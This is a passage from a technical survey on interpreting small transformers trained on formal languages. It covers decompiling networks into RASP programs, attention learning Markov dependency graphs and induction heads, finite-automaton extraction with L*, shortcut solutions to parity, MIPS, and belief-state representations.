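| Neither (3) | even length and an even number of 1s; numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3; no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s |

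The language `(aa)*` consists of strings of a's of even length. Its program compares the current position with the position of the start marker and permits the end of the string at every second step. This works because, with only one letter, the position determines the count. Positions don't help a network count the 1s among randomly placed 0s, which may be why the similar-sounding algorithmic task failed.

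### Do networks that generalize contain simple programs?

Huang and colleagues use these results to support a broader conjecture, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024 and others developed in 2025. If a short RASP program solves a task at all lengths, the conjecture predicts that a transformer trained on short strings will also handle longer ones. The 2025 work uses C-RASP, a dialect that can count symbols and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP reduces to C-RASP when the position variable is removed, the results are rounded and the matrices are slightly restricted.

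The conjecture is about tasks, and it could be true even if no trained network worked like the short program. Decompilation adds evidence about the networks themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that networks that generalize often run simple programs, and that one shouldn't expect to find such programs in networks that don't generalize. Huang's co-author Aleksandra Bakalova goes further in a June 2026 blog post, writing that models which fail to generalize "cannot be decompiled".

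In Huang and colleagues' main comparison of 31 networks for algorithmic tasks, the layer norm assumption held for exactly the 13 that generalized. This is weaker evidence for a link than it first appears, because ten of the other 18 were unfinished versions saved during training, and some of the rest had been picked to show the contrast. Huang and colleagues selected the networks for the main results from up to 108 combinations of size and training settings per task, always taking the one that generalized best, because "for each task we try to get an interpretable model". Selecting networks this way can show that such networks exist, but not how common they are.

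A better test comes from their experiment with random starting points. They chose one design for each of the eight tasks and trained it ten times:

| Task | Runs that generalized | Runs decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s or 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
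| Copying, no symbol repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no pair of symbols repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Generalizing and yielding a program are still linked here, but with exceptions in both directions. At least three networks yielded a program without generalizing, two of them on the interleaved majorities, so the blog post's "cannot" is too strong. These runs may have narrowly failed to generalize, since the network of the same design in the main results only just passed, with 91.7%. At least three other networks generalized but did not yield a program.

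Ten networks trained separately to find the most frequent letter kept seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all gave the same program. They differed in which parts carried it out, a difference as trivial as a rotation. For copying without repeated pairs, seven networks gave four different programs. Huang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for the formal languages, so we don't know whether every network trained on a⁺b⁺c⁺d⁺e⁺ would store its grammar in the direct path.

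### The five failures

The five languages that could not be decompiled pose a problem for the claim, because their networks were right on every test string, even the longest. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in each case. When Huang and colleagues held its divisor constant, the network's answers changed too much.

Two of the failures suggest a limit of the method more than complicated rules. Brackets up to depth 3 follow the same rule as brackets up to depth 2, 4 or 12, with a different number in it, so a short program for depth 3 exists. Binary strings without `000` form a strictly local language, because the last two symbols determine whether another 0 may come, and a table with a handful of columns would be enough to describe it. The method can therefore fail even on local languages, and the clean local tables all come from languages that need only one symbol of context. The results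 don't show whether these two networks learned the simple rule in a way that uses the varying divisor or learned something messier.

A string belongs to the language `{0,1,2}*02*` if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so a network has to remember that symbol through any number of 2s. According to the theory, C-RASP can't express this language, and transformers shouldn't generalize on it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the network scored perfectly because the test was easy, since they did not design especially hard strings. If so, the network does not generalize, and its failure to yield a program fits the conjecture.

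### Networks that only work on short strings

The reverse claim, that networks which fail on long strings lack a simple program, depends on the strings used for comparison. Decompilation normally uses strings of up to 150 symbols. A network that doesn't generalize may behave erratically on the longer ones, and no short program can reproduce erratic behaviour.

Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but poor on strings longer than 100, and repeated the first stage of pruning with short strings only. Three of the six now passed. So a network can follow something close to a simple program within its training range and still fail outside it. The programs wouldn't explain the failure, because they no longer match the network on longer strings.

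The other three still failed, with almost no agreement once the layer norm divisor was fixed. This is evidence that the method doesn't make up programs that aren't in the network. These networks gave the right answers on short strings, so any correct program would have matched them there. If training the gates and constants could produce a correct program from any network, it should have done so here. This control is only partial, because the later steps, which adjust the matrices, were never used.

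The method favors simple programs because pruning penalizes every connection and Huang and colleagues report the shortest program that passes. They find a part of the network that is enough to reproduce its answers, but the full network may also contain backup mechanisms that pruning removed because they weren't needed. The choice of λ seems to matter little. For 10 of 21 networks, every successful pruning run gave the same program, and for 17 the runs differed at most in keeping more or fewer of the same connections.

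### Programs that change during training

Huang and colleagues followed two copying networks through training, and both became decompilable late. After 1,400 steps, one of them correctly copied 99.9% of strings of up to 50 symbols, 99.2% of those between 51 and 100, and 81% of the longest. It still failed the layer norm test, which it passed only at the end of training. The network probably already had a copying mechanism at 1,400 steps, since it copied strings of up to 100 symbols almost without error, but one that still depended on layer norm's varying divisor. If so, the test detects a simple program later than it forms.

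The other network, which copied strings without repeated pairs, already yielded a program after 3,300 training steps. This program found its place in the original string by looking for matches of the current symbol and the previous one, and adding the two scores. The program from the finished network was more complicated and harder to read, and used an MLP to combine three neighbouring symbols into a single variable. Both versions of the network copied nearly all the test strings correctly, so the further training brought no visible gain.

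### How far the results reach

All these networks are small, with at most four layers, and they use absolute positions, so the matrix P has a separate column for each position. Such a network can't process a string with more symbols than P has columns. To prepare the networks for strings of 150 symbols, Huang and colleagues started the short training strings at random positions, so that training updated every column. The networks therefore generalize to longer strings but not to new positions, and the program for `(aa)*` depends on having learned about each position. Most current language models represent positions in other ways. Huang and colleagues chose absolute positions because the theory of length generalization is most developed for them.

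Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to language models. In their conference slides, they consider it unlikely that a short RASP program could capture a whole language model, though parts of one might follow short programs. Copying is the best candidate, because the program extracted from one of the small copying networks works like the copying heads in real language models.

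## Markov sources: attention weights that reproduce a hidden dependency graph

Every string of a⁺b⁺c⁺d⁺e⁺ follows the same successor table, so a network can store the table in its weights. If the table changes from string to string but the pattern of which positions depend on which stays the same, it is more useful for the network to store the pattern than any one table. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer learns the pattern in this situation, and that the pattern can be read from a matrix of attention weights.

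### Markov chains and hidden parents

A Markov chain produces a sequence by choosing each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend only on the symbol before it. A transition matrix π lists these probabilities, where π(b | a) is the probability that b follows a.

Nichani and colleagues use a more general source. Each position i has at most one "parent" p(i), which can be any earlier position, and the symbol at i depends on the symbol at p(i). A graph with an arrow from each parent to its children records these dependencies. In an ordinary Markov chain, the parent is always the previous position.

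All training sequences share one graph, which the network never sees. Each sequence is generated as follows:

1. Draw a new transition matrix π at random.
2. Fill the positions in order. If a position has a parent, draw its symbol from π, given the parent's symbol. Otherwise, draw it according to μ, the long-run frequencies of the symbols under π.
3. Draw the last symbol uniformly at random. The network has to predict one more symbol, which comes from π, given the last one.

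Take a graph in which position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, and position 2 is the parent of position 4. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever the column is the row's parent:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose these positions hold `abba`, the last symbol is another b, and we want to predict the next one. According to the graph, a leads to b twice (positions 1 to 2 and 1 to 3) and b leads to a once (positions 2 to 4). The only evidence about what follows b therefore favours a. Someone who treated `abba` as an ordinary Markov chain would see b followed once by b and once by a, and would call the two equally likely.

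### A transformer with two trainable matrices

Nichani and colleagues use a "disentangled" transformer, which appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so that different kinds of information can't overlap. Every symbol and position has its own coordinate. They prove that any transformer without MLPs or layer normalisation can be rewritten this way without changing its outputs. The new attention matrices are products such as Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P, which don't depend on the choice of axes.

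They first trained disentangled transformers with all weights starting at zero, on sequences of 20 positions and 10 symbols. Only three blocks of weights grew large. For the theorem, they fixed one of these blocks, held all the small weights at zero, and trained the remaining two blocks. Call these A, which scores positions against positions, and B, which scores symbols against symbols. If x_j is a list with a 1 for the symbol at position j and zeros elsewhere, the model works like this:

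1. A softmax over row i of A gives the fractions a_ij of attention that position i pays to itself and each earlier position j. Position i receives the mixture m_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j.
2. The last position, T, gives each position i the score x_Tᵀ B m_i. Another softmax turns these scores into fractions b_i.
3. The predicted probabilities are Σ_i b_i x_i.

If A is a large multiple of the adjacency matrix, m_i is the symbol at i's parent. If B is a large multiple of the identity matrix, the last position attends to the positions whose parent holds the last position's symbol. In the example, the last symbol is b, and only position 4 has a b as its parent. Position 4 holds an a, so the model predicts a. In a long sequence, the model predicts each symbol according to how often it occurred as the child of a b, which estimates π(· | b). Positions without a parent add a small error.

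### Why the parent's weight grows fastest

In the proof, A starts at zero and B at a small multiple of the identity. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce the prediction error, first changes only A and then only B.

While B is small, the last position attends to all positions almost equally, so the model predicts each symbol according to its frequency in the sequence. Raising A_ij has a small effect on this. It makes the symbol at i a little more likely whenever the last symbol equals the symbol at j. That is an improvement if π really does favour the symbol at i after the symbol at j. Accordingly, Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient for long sequences depends on the quantity

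g_ij = average of π(s_i | s_j) / μ(s_i), minus 1,

where s_i and s_j are the symbols at the two positions. The average is over all transition matrices and all sequences. If the two positions are unrelated, the ratio averages 1 and g_ij is zero.

We can calculate g for the four positions if we choose a simple source. Let there be two symbols. In half of all sequences, a child repeats its parent's symbol with probability 0.9, and in the other half it switches to the other symbol with probability 0.9. Both symbols have a long-run frequency of 1/2, so the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a likely pair and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for an unlikely one. A child and its parent form a likely pair 90% of the time, which gives g = 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.64. The full matrix is:

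| g | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | | |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0 |

In the row for each position that has a parent, the parent's entry is the largest. Positions 3 and 4 are also related because both descend from position 1, but their entry is smaller. The entry for positions 1 and 4 is zero because the contributions from the two kinds of sequence cancel out. In both kinds, a grandchild usually equals its grandparent, which fits a source that repeats symbols and contradicts one that switches them.

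The proof that the parent always has the largest g uses mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. Nichani and colleagues use a version called χ²-mutual information. When j is the parent of i, g_ij equals the mutual information between them. For any other earlier position j, g_ij is at most the average of the mutual information between i and its parent and the mutual information between i and j. By the data-processing inequality, if W affects Z only through Y, then W can't reveal more about Z than Y does. Every earlier position is related to i only through i's parent, so none can reveal more about i than the parent does. In the example, the mutual information with position 4 is 0.64 for position 2, 0.41 for position 1 and 0.26 for position 3.

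The softmax adds one complication. Each step of training changes A_ij in proportion to

a_ij (g_ij − Σ_k a_ik g_ik),

so a weight grows only if its g is above the current average for its row. In row 4 the attention starts out equal and the average is 0.26, which means that the weight for position 3 initially rises along with the parent's. As attention shifts to position 2, the average climbs past 0.41 and the weight for position 3 starts to fall.

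According to the theorem, at the end of training every position with a parent puts at least 1 − C/T of its attention on that parent, where T is the sequence length and C doesn't depend on T. Positions without a parent keep spreading their attention almost evenly. The prediction error approaches the lowest possible value as sequences get longer, provided that the graph doesn't have too many branches. If every position had the same parent, for example, a sequence would only contain examples of what follows one symbol. Nichani and colleagues also prove that the trained model predicts well for transition matrices unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too rare, which it could not do if it had memorised particular matrices.

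In experiments on 20 random graphs, an average of 84% of each position's attention went to its parent, a clear but imperfect match with the adjacency matrix for sequences of only 20 symbols. Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer with MLPs, and its average attention pattern again resembled the graph. That evidence comes from activations rather than weights. The model also had 30 coordinates for its 10 symbols and 20 positions, so it had little need to store different things in overlapping directions.

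### Induction heads

For an ordinary Markov chain, the adjacency matrix has its 1s one step below the diagonal, and the first layer fetches the previous symbol. The second layer attends to positions whose previous symbol matches the current one and copies the symbols there. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues named attention heads that do this "induction heads". They are the copying heads that GPT-6 Astra identified in the MIT experiment.

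Huang and colleagues extracted the same mechanism from a transformer trained to copy strings in which no symbol occurs twice. Apart from some special rules for markers such as the separator between the original and the copy, the program amounts to this:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
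prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

The variable `a1` holds the previous symbol at each position. To continue a copy of `cad` after the c, the program looks for a position where `a1` is c. This is the second position, which holds an a, so a comes next. The bias gives the end marker the highest score when no other symbol has a high score.

The condition `k==q-1` is the adjacency matrix of a Markov chain, and `k==q` is the identity matrix that B approaches in the theorem. Huang and colleagues found both in a transformer trained in the usual way, with all its weights free to change. A network trained to copy strings backwards contained an "anti-induction" version, which retrieves the symbol before the match instead of the one after it.

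A head can copy from a single match, but to predict a Markov chain it has to average over all earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues call such a head a statistical induction head in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024). If *b* followed six of the eight earlier occurrences of *a*, the head gives *b* a probability of 6/8. When there are two symbols and all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best possible estimate is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7. The difference shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

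### Three stages of training

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on Markov chains with two or three symbols, drawing a new transition matrix for each sequence. The error fell in two sudden drops with a long plateau between them. To find out what the network was doing at each point, they compared its predictions with those of simple strategies, and they looked at its attention. They also studied a simplified model with one set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and one for which symbols the second layer matches. In this model, each strategy corresponds to a pattern of weights:

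| Stage | Prediction | First-layer weights | Second-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | all symbols equally likely | equal for all distances | zero |
| Unigram | by each symbol's frequency in the sequence | largest for the current position | about equal for all pairs of symbols |
| Bigram | by what followed the current symbol earlier | largest for one step back | largest for identical symbols |

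The transformer's attention starts out even and ends with the bigram pattern. A transformer with only one layer never made the second drop.

The unigram stage seems to delay learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains whose symbol frequencies carry no useful information, the networks reached the bigram solution much faster and with almost no plateau. On chains where each symbol depends on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went through four stages, the last of which was a trigram stage.

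Just before the second drop, the first layer began to attend more to positions one, three and five steps back, although only the position one step back is useful. The simple source above suggests why. In an ordinary chain with those transition probabilities, g is 0.64 one step back, 0.41 three steps back and 0.26 five steps back, but zero two and four steps back. The useless weights grow because they are correlated with the right answer, like the weight between positions 3 and 4. Weights saved partway through training can therefore show dependencies that the source doesn't have.

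### What the proofs leave out

In the theorem of Nichani and colleagues, B starts as a multiple of the identity, so the second layer already matches identical symbols when the first begins to learn. The gradient for A is proportional to B's starting size, so it would vanish if B started at zero. In the simplified model of Edelman and colleagues, gradient descent itself produces this order. Its first step favours identical symbols in the second layer, and only its second step favours the previous position in the first. They saw signs of the same order in real transformers, but the evidence was less clear. Their proof leaves out the softmax, covers only two steps of training, and switches to especially informative sequences for the second step.

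Nichani and colleagues assume exact gradients, averaged over all possible sequences, a source that treats all symbols alike on average, and training in two stages. Their experiments suggest that only the proof needs the two stages, since the same patterns appeared when they trained all the weights together from zero. Later theory has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for chains that depend on any fixed number of preceding symbols, but its proof that training succeeds also uses two stages and assumes that the MLP already computes its part correctly.

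Graphs with several parents per position are harder to learn, because several attention heads have to divide the parents among themselves. Nichani and colleagues found that the heads do this in practice if the weights start out slightly random, but they didn't prove it. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the attention in a single layer converges to the graph's adjacency matrix under a different training objective. This objective replaces next-symbol prediction and assigns each head its own kind of dependency, so that the heads don't all settle on the same parent. The proof shows that attention weights can represent a graph with several parents per position, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces one.

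Weights are harder to interpret in more realistic networks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the connections in two-layer transformers with MLPs by replacing the signal through each connection with its average. The networks had induction heads, which don't need an MLP, but the information for matching symbols mostly passed through the first MLP. A researcher who looked for the identity matrix only in the direct products of embedding and attention matrices could miss the mechanism. In deeper networks, each position's vector already mixes information from many other positions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) therefore recovers dependencies by measuring how sensitive the output is to each input, instead of using attention.

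### Stored graphs and estimated probabilities

In these experiments, the weights store which positions to compare, and the network estimates the transition probabilities from each input. It divides the work this way because all the training inputs share the same dependency graph but have different transition probabilities. The division changes if the training data changes.

Gibson and colleagues drew a fixed number of transition matrices before training and generated every sequence from one of them. With few matrices, the network memorised them. It used the sequence to identify which matrix had generated it, then retrieved the probabilities from its weights, and it failed on sequences from new matrices. With many matrices, the network formed an induction head and could handle sequences from new matrices. With an intermediate number, it first learned to estimate the probabilities, then switched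 to memorising them with more training.

The first layer attended to the previous symbol both in the networks that had fully memorised the matrices and in those with induction heads. This pattern shows that a network uses the chain's graph, but not where it gets the probabilities. The two kinds of network differ in the second layer. In networks with induction heads, this layer attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In memorising networks, it gathers information from the whole sequence to identify the matrix, and the second MLP helps turn this into a prediction.

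Transformers can also learn to infer the dependency graph from the input. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (ICLR 2026) describes transformers trained on sequences that each have a new, random graph, so the model must work out which positions matter in each one. The trained models came close to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each possible graph's prediction by how well that graph explains the sequence so far. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) reports a similar result for a source in which the importance of each earlier token is hidden. The trained networks matched a three-layer design that estimates this importance with one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method. The weights of such networks hold only a procedure for inferring the dependencies, so they contain no adjacency matrix for a particular sequence.

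## Regular languages: extracting finite-state machines from trained networks

In a Markov chain, one earlier symbol determines the probabilities for the next. In most regular languages, what may come next depends on the whole string so far, but the state of a finite-state machine contains all the information needed from that string. A finite table of how each symbol changes the state is therefore a complete grammar. Researchers have tried to recover such tables from trained neural networks since the early 1990s.

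### States and outputs

The standard machine of this kind is the deterministic finite automaton. It begins in a fixed start state, a table gives the next state for every state and symbol, and some of the states count as accepting. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts it if the last state is an accepting one. For parity ("is the number of 1s odd?"), two states are enough:

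| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd | no |
| odd | odd | even | yes |

A Moore machine works the same way, except that each state can have any output, not only yes or no. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) point out in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that the usual ways of training a network on a regular language all amount to imitating a Moore machine. The network may have to name the current state, accept or reject the string, or mark the permitted next symbols. These tasks share one transition table and differ only in their outputs.

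Many automata also have a "garbage" state for strings that no further symbols can make valid. In the language of strings with only 1s, the first 0 leads to this state, and no later symbol leads out of it.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

Finding the smallest automaton that fits a list of examples is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. In 1987, Dana Angluin published an algorithm called L\* that avoids this difficulty by choosing its own examples. It sends two kinds of query to a "teacher" who knows the language. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher provides a string on which it fails.

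For parity, L\* first asks about the empty string and the two strings of one symbol. The answers for the empty string and for 0 are both "no", so 0 seems to lead back to the starting state. The answer for 1 is "yes", so 1 must lead to a new state. L\* then extends the string 1 by each symbol:

| String | Odd number of 1s? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | first state |
| 0 | no | 0 leads from the first state back to it |
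| 1 | yes | 1 leads to a second state |
| 10 | yes | 0 leads from the second state back to it |
| 11 | no | 1 leads from the second state to the first |

Every transition now has a destination, and the equivalence query confirms that the automaton is correct.

Parity is unusually easy because its two states have different outputs. Suppose the question is instead whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The strings 1 and 11 both get the answer "no", so L\* at first treats them as one state and proposes an automaton that never accepts again after a 1. The teacher replies with the counterexample 111. L\* now has to explain why another 1 changes the answer after 11 but not after 1, so it adds a column for what happens when a 1 follows:

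| String | Answer | Answer with a 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

The three different rows are the three states of the correct automaton. In general, L\* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that separates them.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Extraction began with recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and store a vector h as memory. The same weights compute each new h from the previous h and the new symbol, so the network resembles an automaton with infinitely many states. In 1991, Lee Giles and colleagues divided the space of these vectors into regions and treated each region as a state. Christian Omlin and Giles developed the method further in the 1990s, and Henrik Jacobsson reviewed the research on rule extraction in 2005.

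In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav combined this approach with L\*. A trained network can answer membership queries, but nobody can compare it with an automaton on infinitely many strings. They built a second automaton from regions of the network's memory and searched for conflicts between it and L\*'s automaton. If L\*'s automaton and the network classify a string differently, the string is a counterexample. If one region corresponds to two of L\*'s states, the region is too coarse and must be split.

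A transformer has no memory vector that it updates from symbol to symbol, so Adriaensen and Maene used the vector just before the unembedding matrix. They trained one-layer transformers with a residual stream of 16 numbers to predict an automaton's state on strings of 32 symbols. They did three runs for each of seven languages. The percentages below are for the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols. In the "walk" languages, the two symbols move a marker left or right along a row of squares, and moving into a wall has no effect.

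| Language | Network correct | Extracted automaton agrees with network | Runs that gave the correct automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| First symbol is 1 | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Walk on two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Walk on three squares | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets up to depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets up to depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
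| Parity | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that whenever a transformer learned its language, they extracted the correct automaton. The parity row shows that they could also extract it from a transformer that hadn't learned the language. Two of the three runs gave the perfect two-state automaton within a quarter of a second, although the networks were no better than chance at the end of long strings and typically made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. The search for conflicts had presumably covered only strings short enough for the networks to get right. So a correct automaton is weak evidence that the network follows it, unless someone also compares the two on long strings.

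The method did reveal a mistake that was not visible from the training data. When Adriaensen and Maene trained networks only on valid strings, the extracted automata for three languages were correct except that they lacked the garbage state, where invalid strings end up. The automaton for "only 1s" had a single state, so it accepted every string. It agreed with its network on every test prediction, which shows that the network had also learned to accept every string. This behavior fits the network's training data perfectly.

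Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, used a less direct method. They trained BERT, a type of transformer that reads a whole text at once, to accept or reject strings. They then trained a recurrent network to imitate BERT's answers and final vectors, and extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. BERT learned 11 of 16 languages, and for these the automata matched its answers on at least 95% of strings. The match was complete for eight languages, including `(abab)*` and the binary strings without `000`. Huang and colleagues could not turn a perfect network into a D-RASP program for either of those two. Extracting an automaton is easier because it only has to reproduce the network's answers.

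The five languages that BERT failed to learn all involve counting or arithmetic, such as parity and binary numbers divisible by 3. For all of them except parity, the automata agreed with the transformer on 69% to 76% of strings, compared with about 50% for guessing. For parity, agreement was 99.6%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the recurrent network from which the automaton was extracted agreed with the transformer only half the time.

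For divisibility by 3, the extracted automaton had around 30 states, although three are enough. Zhang and colleagues take such large automata as evidence that the transformer memorised long patterns instead of learning the rule. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton describes the imitator and not the transformer. In this case, the imitator agreed with the transformer on only 65% of strings, which supports their objection, because some of the 30 states may have come from the imitator.

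### The right states without the steps

Even an automaton that matches a transformer on every string only describes its behaviour, not how the weights produce the answers. The obvious way for a transformer to run an automaton is to apply the transition table once per layer, which would take 100 layers for a string of 100 symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies alternative solutions called shortcuts, which compute the correct states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the length of the string.

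One shortcut works for every automaton, because each symbol stands for a function from states to states, and two such functions can be combined into one before the current state is known. In the parity automaton, 0 means "keep the state" and 1 means "flip it". To process `1101`, one layer combines the first two symbols, both flips, into a keep, and the last two, a keep and a flip, into a flip. The next layer combines these results into a flip, so the string leads from even to odd. Each layer halves the number of functions, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols.

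Parity has an even shorter solution with a single layer. Evenly spread attention gives the fraction of 1s and so, as in the RASP program that counts brackets, their number k. The MLP then only has to turn k into 0 or 1. If r is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the expression

k − 2r(k − 1) + 2r(k − 2) − 2r(k − 3) + …

gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for k = 0, 1, 2, 3. Each r is one hidden unit of the MLP, so every additional 1 in the string requires another unit. The weights of such a network contain a zigzag line and no transition table. Beyond the last unit, the line continues straight and the answers are wrong.

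Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a large class of automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for strings of any length, although longer strings may need wider layers. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break these automata down into counters and resettable memory cells, much as whole numbers factor into primes. The automaton that tracks arbitrary reorderings of five objects is one exception. A fixed-depth shortcut for it would settle a major open question in complexity theory in a way that most researchers don't expect.

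To test whether training produces shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata and strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate. Sixteen layers can't apply a transition table 100 times one after another, so these networks must have used shortcuts of some kind.

Liu and colleagues don't claim to know which shortcuts the networks learned, and they could interpret only a few simple models. In a network for the walk language, some attention heads located the last time the marker was at a wall, as in a two-layer solution the researchers had built by hand. On parity, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and the networks did poorly on strings with an unusual number of 1s. These errors fit a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd. An unusual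 count would not affect a network that flipped a state at each 1. LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfect in the same tests and on longer strings.

When Liu and colleagues had transformers write out each intermediate state and favour recent positions, the models also learned the step-by-step method and handled long strings perfectly. The failure on long strings therefore comes from how an ordinary transformer learns to compute parity in one pass. The shortcut it learns agrees with the automaton on the strings that a brief round of queries is likely to cover.

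### Parity in 2026

More training data doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) built an automaton with probabilistic transitions to generate training text. It has two branches, one for strings of a's and one for strings with an odd number of b's. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformers' prediction error in the "odd" state levelled off, while the LSTMs' error fell to about a tenth of the transformers'.

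Raising the probability of the parity branch produces more parity examples, but it also changes the typical string length and other properties of the text, which can confound the measurement. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore developed a way to sample text in which a chosen transition occurs an exact number of times, without changing the automaton.

With ordinary sampling across random automata with 50 states, networks appeared to get worse at predicting a symbol as its number of occurrences rose to about 250, and to improve only after that. This happened because the automata that naturally produce few examples of a symbol were easier to learn. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues corrected for this by setting the number of occurrences directly, more examples helped from the start. Comparisons of which languages transformers can learn may therefore partly reflect how often the relevant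 rule appeared in training.

### Recurrent networks turned into code

In a recurrent network, unlike in a transformer, the transition table has an obvious place in the weights, namely the function that computes each new h. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) developed MIPS, a method that converts this function into Python code. They trained recurrent networks on 62 tasks involving lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers, and searched for the smallest network that solved each task perfectly.

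The weights of these networks look random for the same reason the rotated three-word network's weights do. If the update has the form h_i = W h_{i−1} + V x_i + b, replacing W with AWA⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as long as the other weights change to match. MIPS chooses an A that makes AWA⁻¹ as close to diagonal as possible, so that the coordinates of h hardly affect each other. It then rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

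Next, MIPS runs the network and examines the values of the vector h. For binary addition, 10,000 of these vectors formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. In other tasks the vectors lie on a grid. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can replace them with those whole numbers. Once the states are bits or whole numbers, the network's update becomes a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

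MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most capable model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in each of MIPS's 30 failures, a small network had a working algorithm that the method couldn't express as code. The successes are better evidence of how a network computes than an automaton from L\*, because MIPS derives the program from the network's own states and the function that updates them.

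### Beliefs about a hidden state

An automaton's state is certain once we have read the string. If a source makes random choices and we see only its symbols, we may not know which state it is in. The best we can do is keep a probability for each state, which researchers call a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain this with a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states, depending on which of these comes next. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point would update their beliefs as follows:

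| Symbols seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `1` | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| `10` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| `11` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row follows because the source was certain to produce a 1 if it was in the "1 is next" state and had a 50% chance of doing so if it was in the random state. It is therefore twice as likely to have been in the "1 is next" state, which leads to the random state.

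The first and third rows give the same probability for the next symbol, but if that symbol is a 0, the one after it is a 1 with probability 2/3 in the first case and with certainty in the third. A network that kept only its next-symbol prediction would lose this distinction, so Shai and colleagues expected trained transformers to represent the whole belief.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a source called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The map's outputs formed the fractal, including for inputs they hadn't used for fitting. When they instead fitted the map to beliefs assigned to the wrong inputs, it sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

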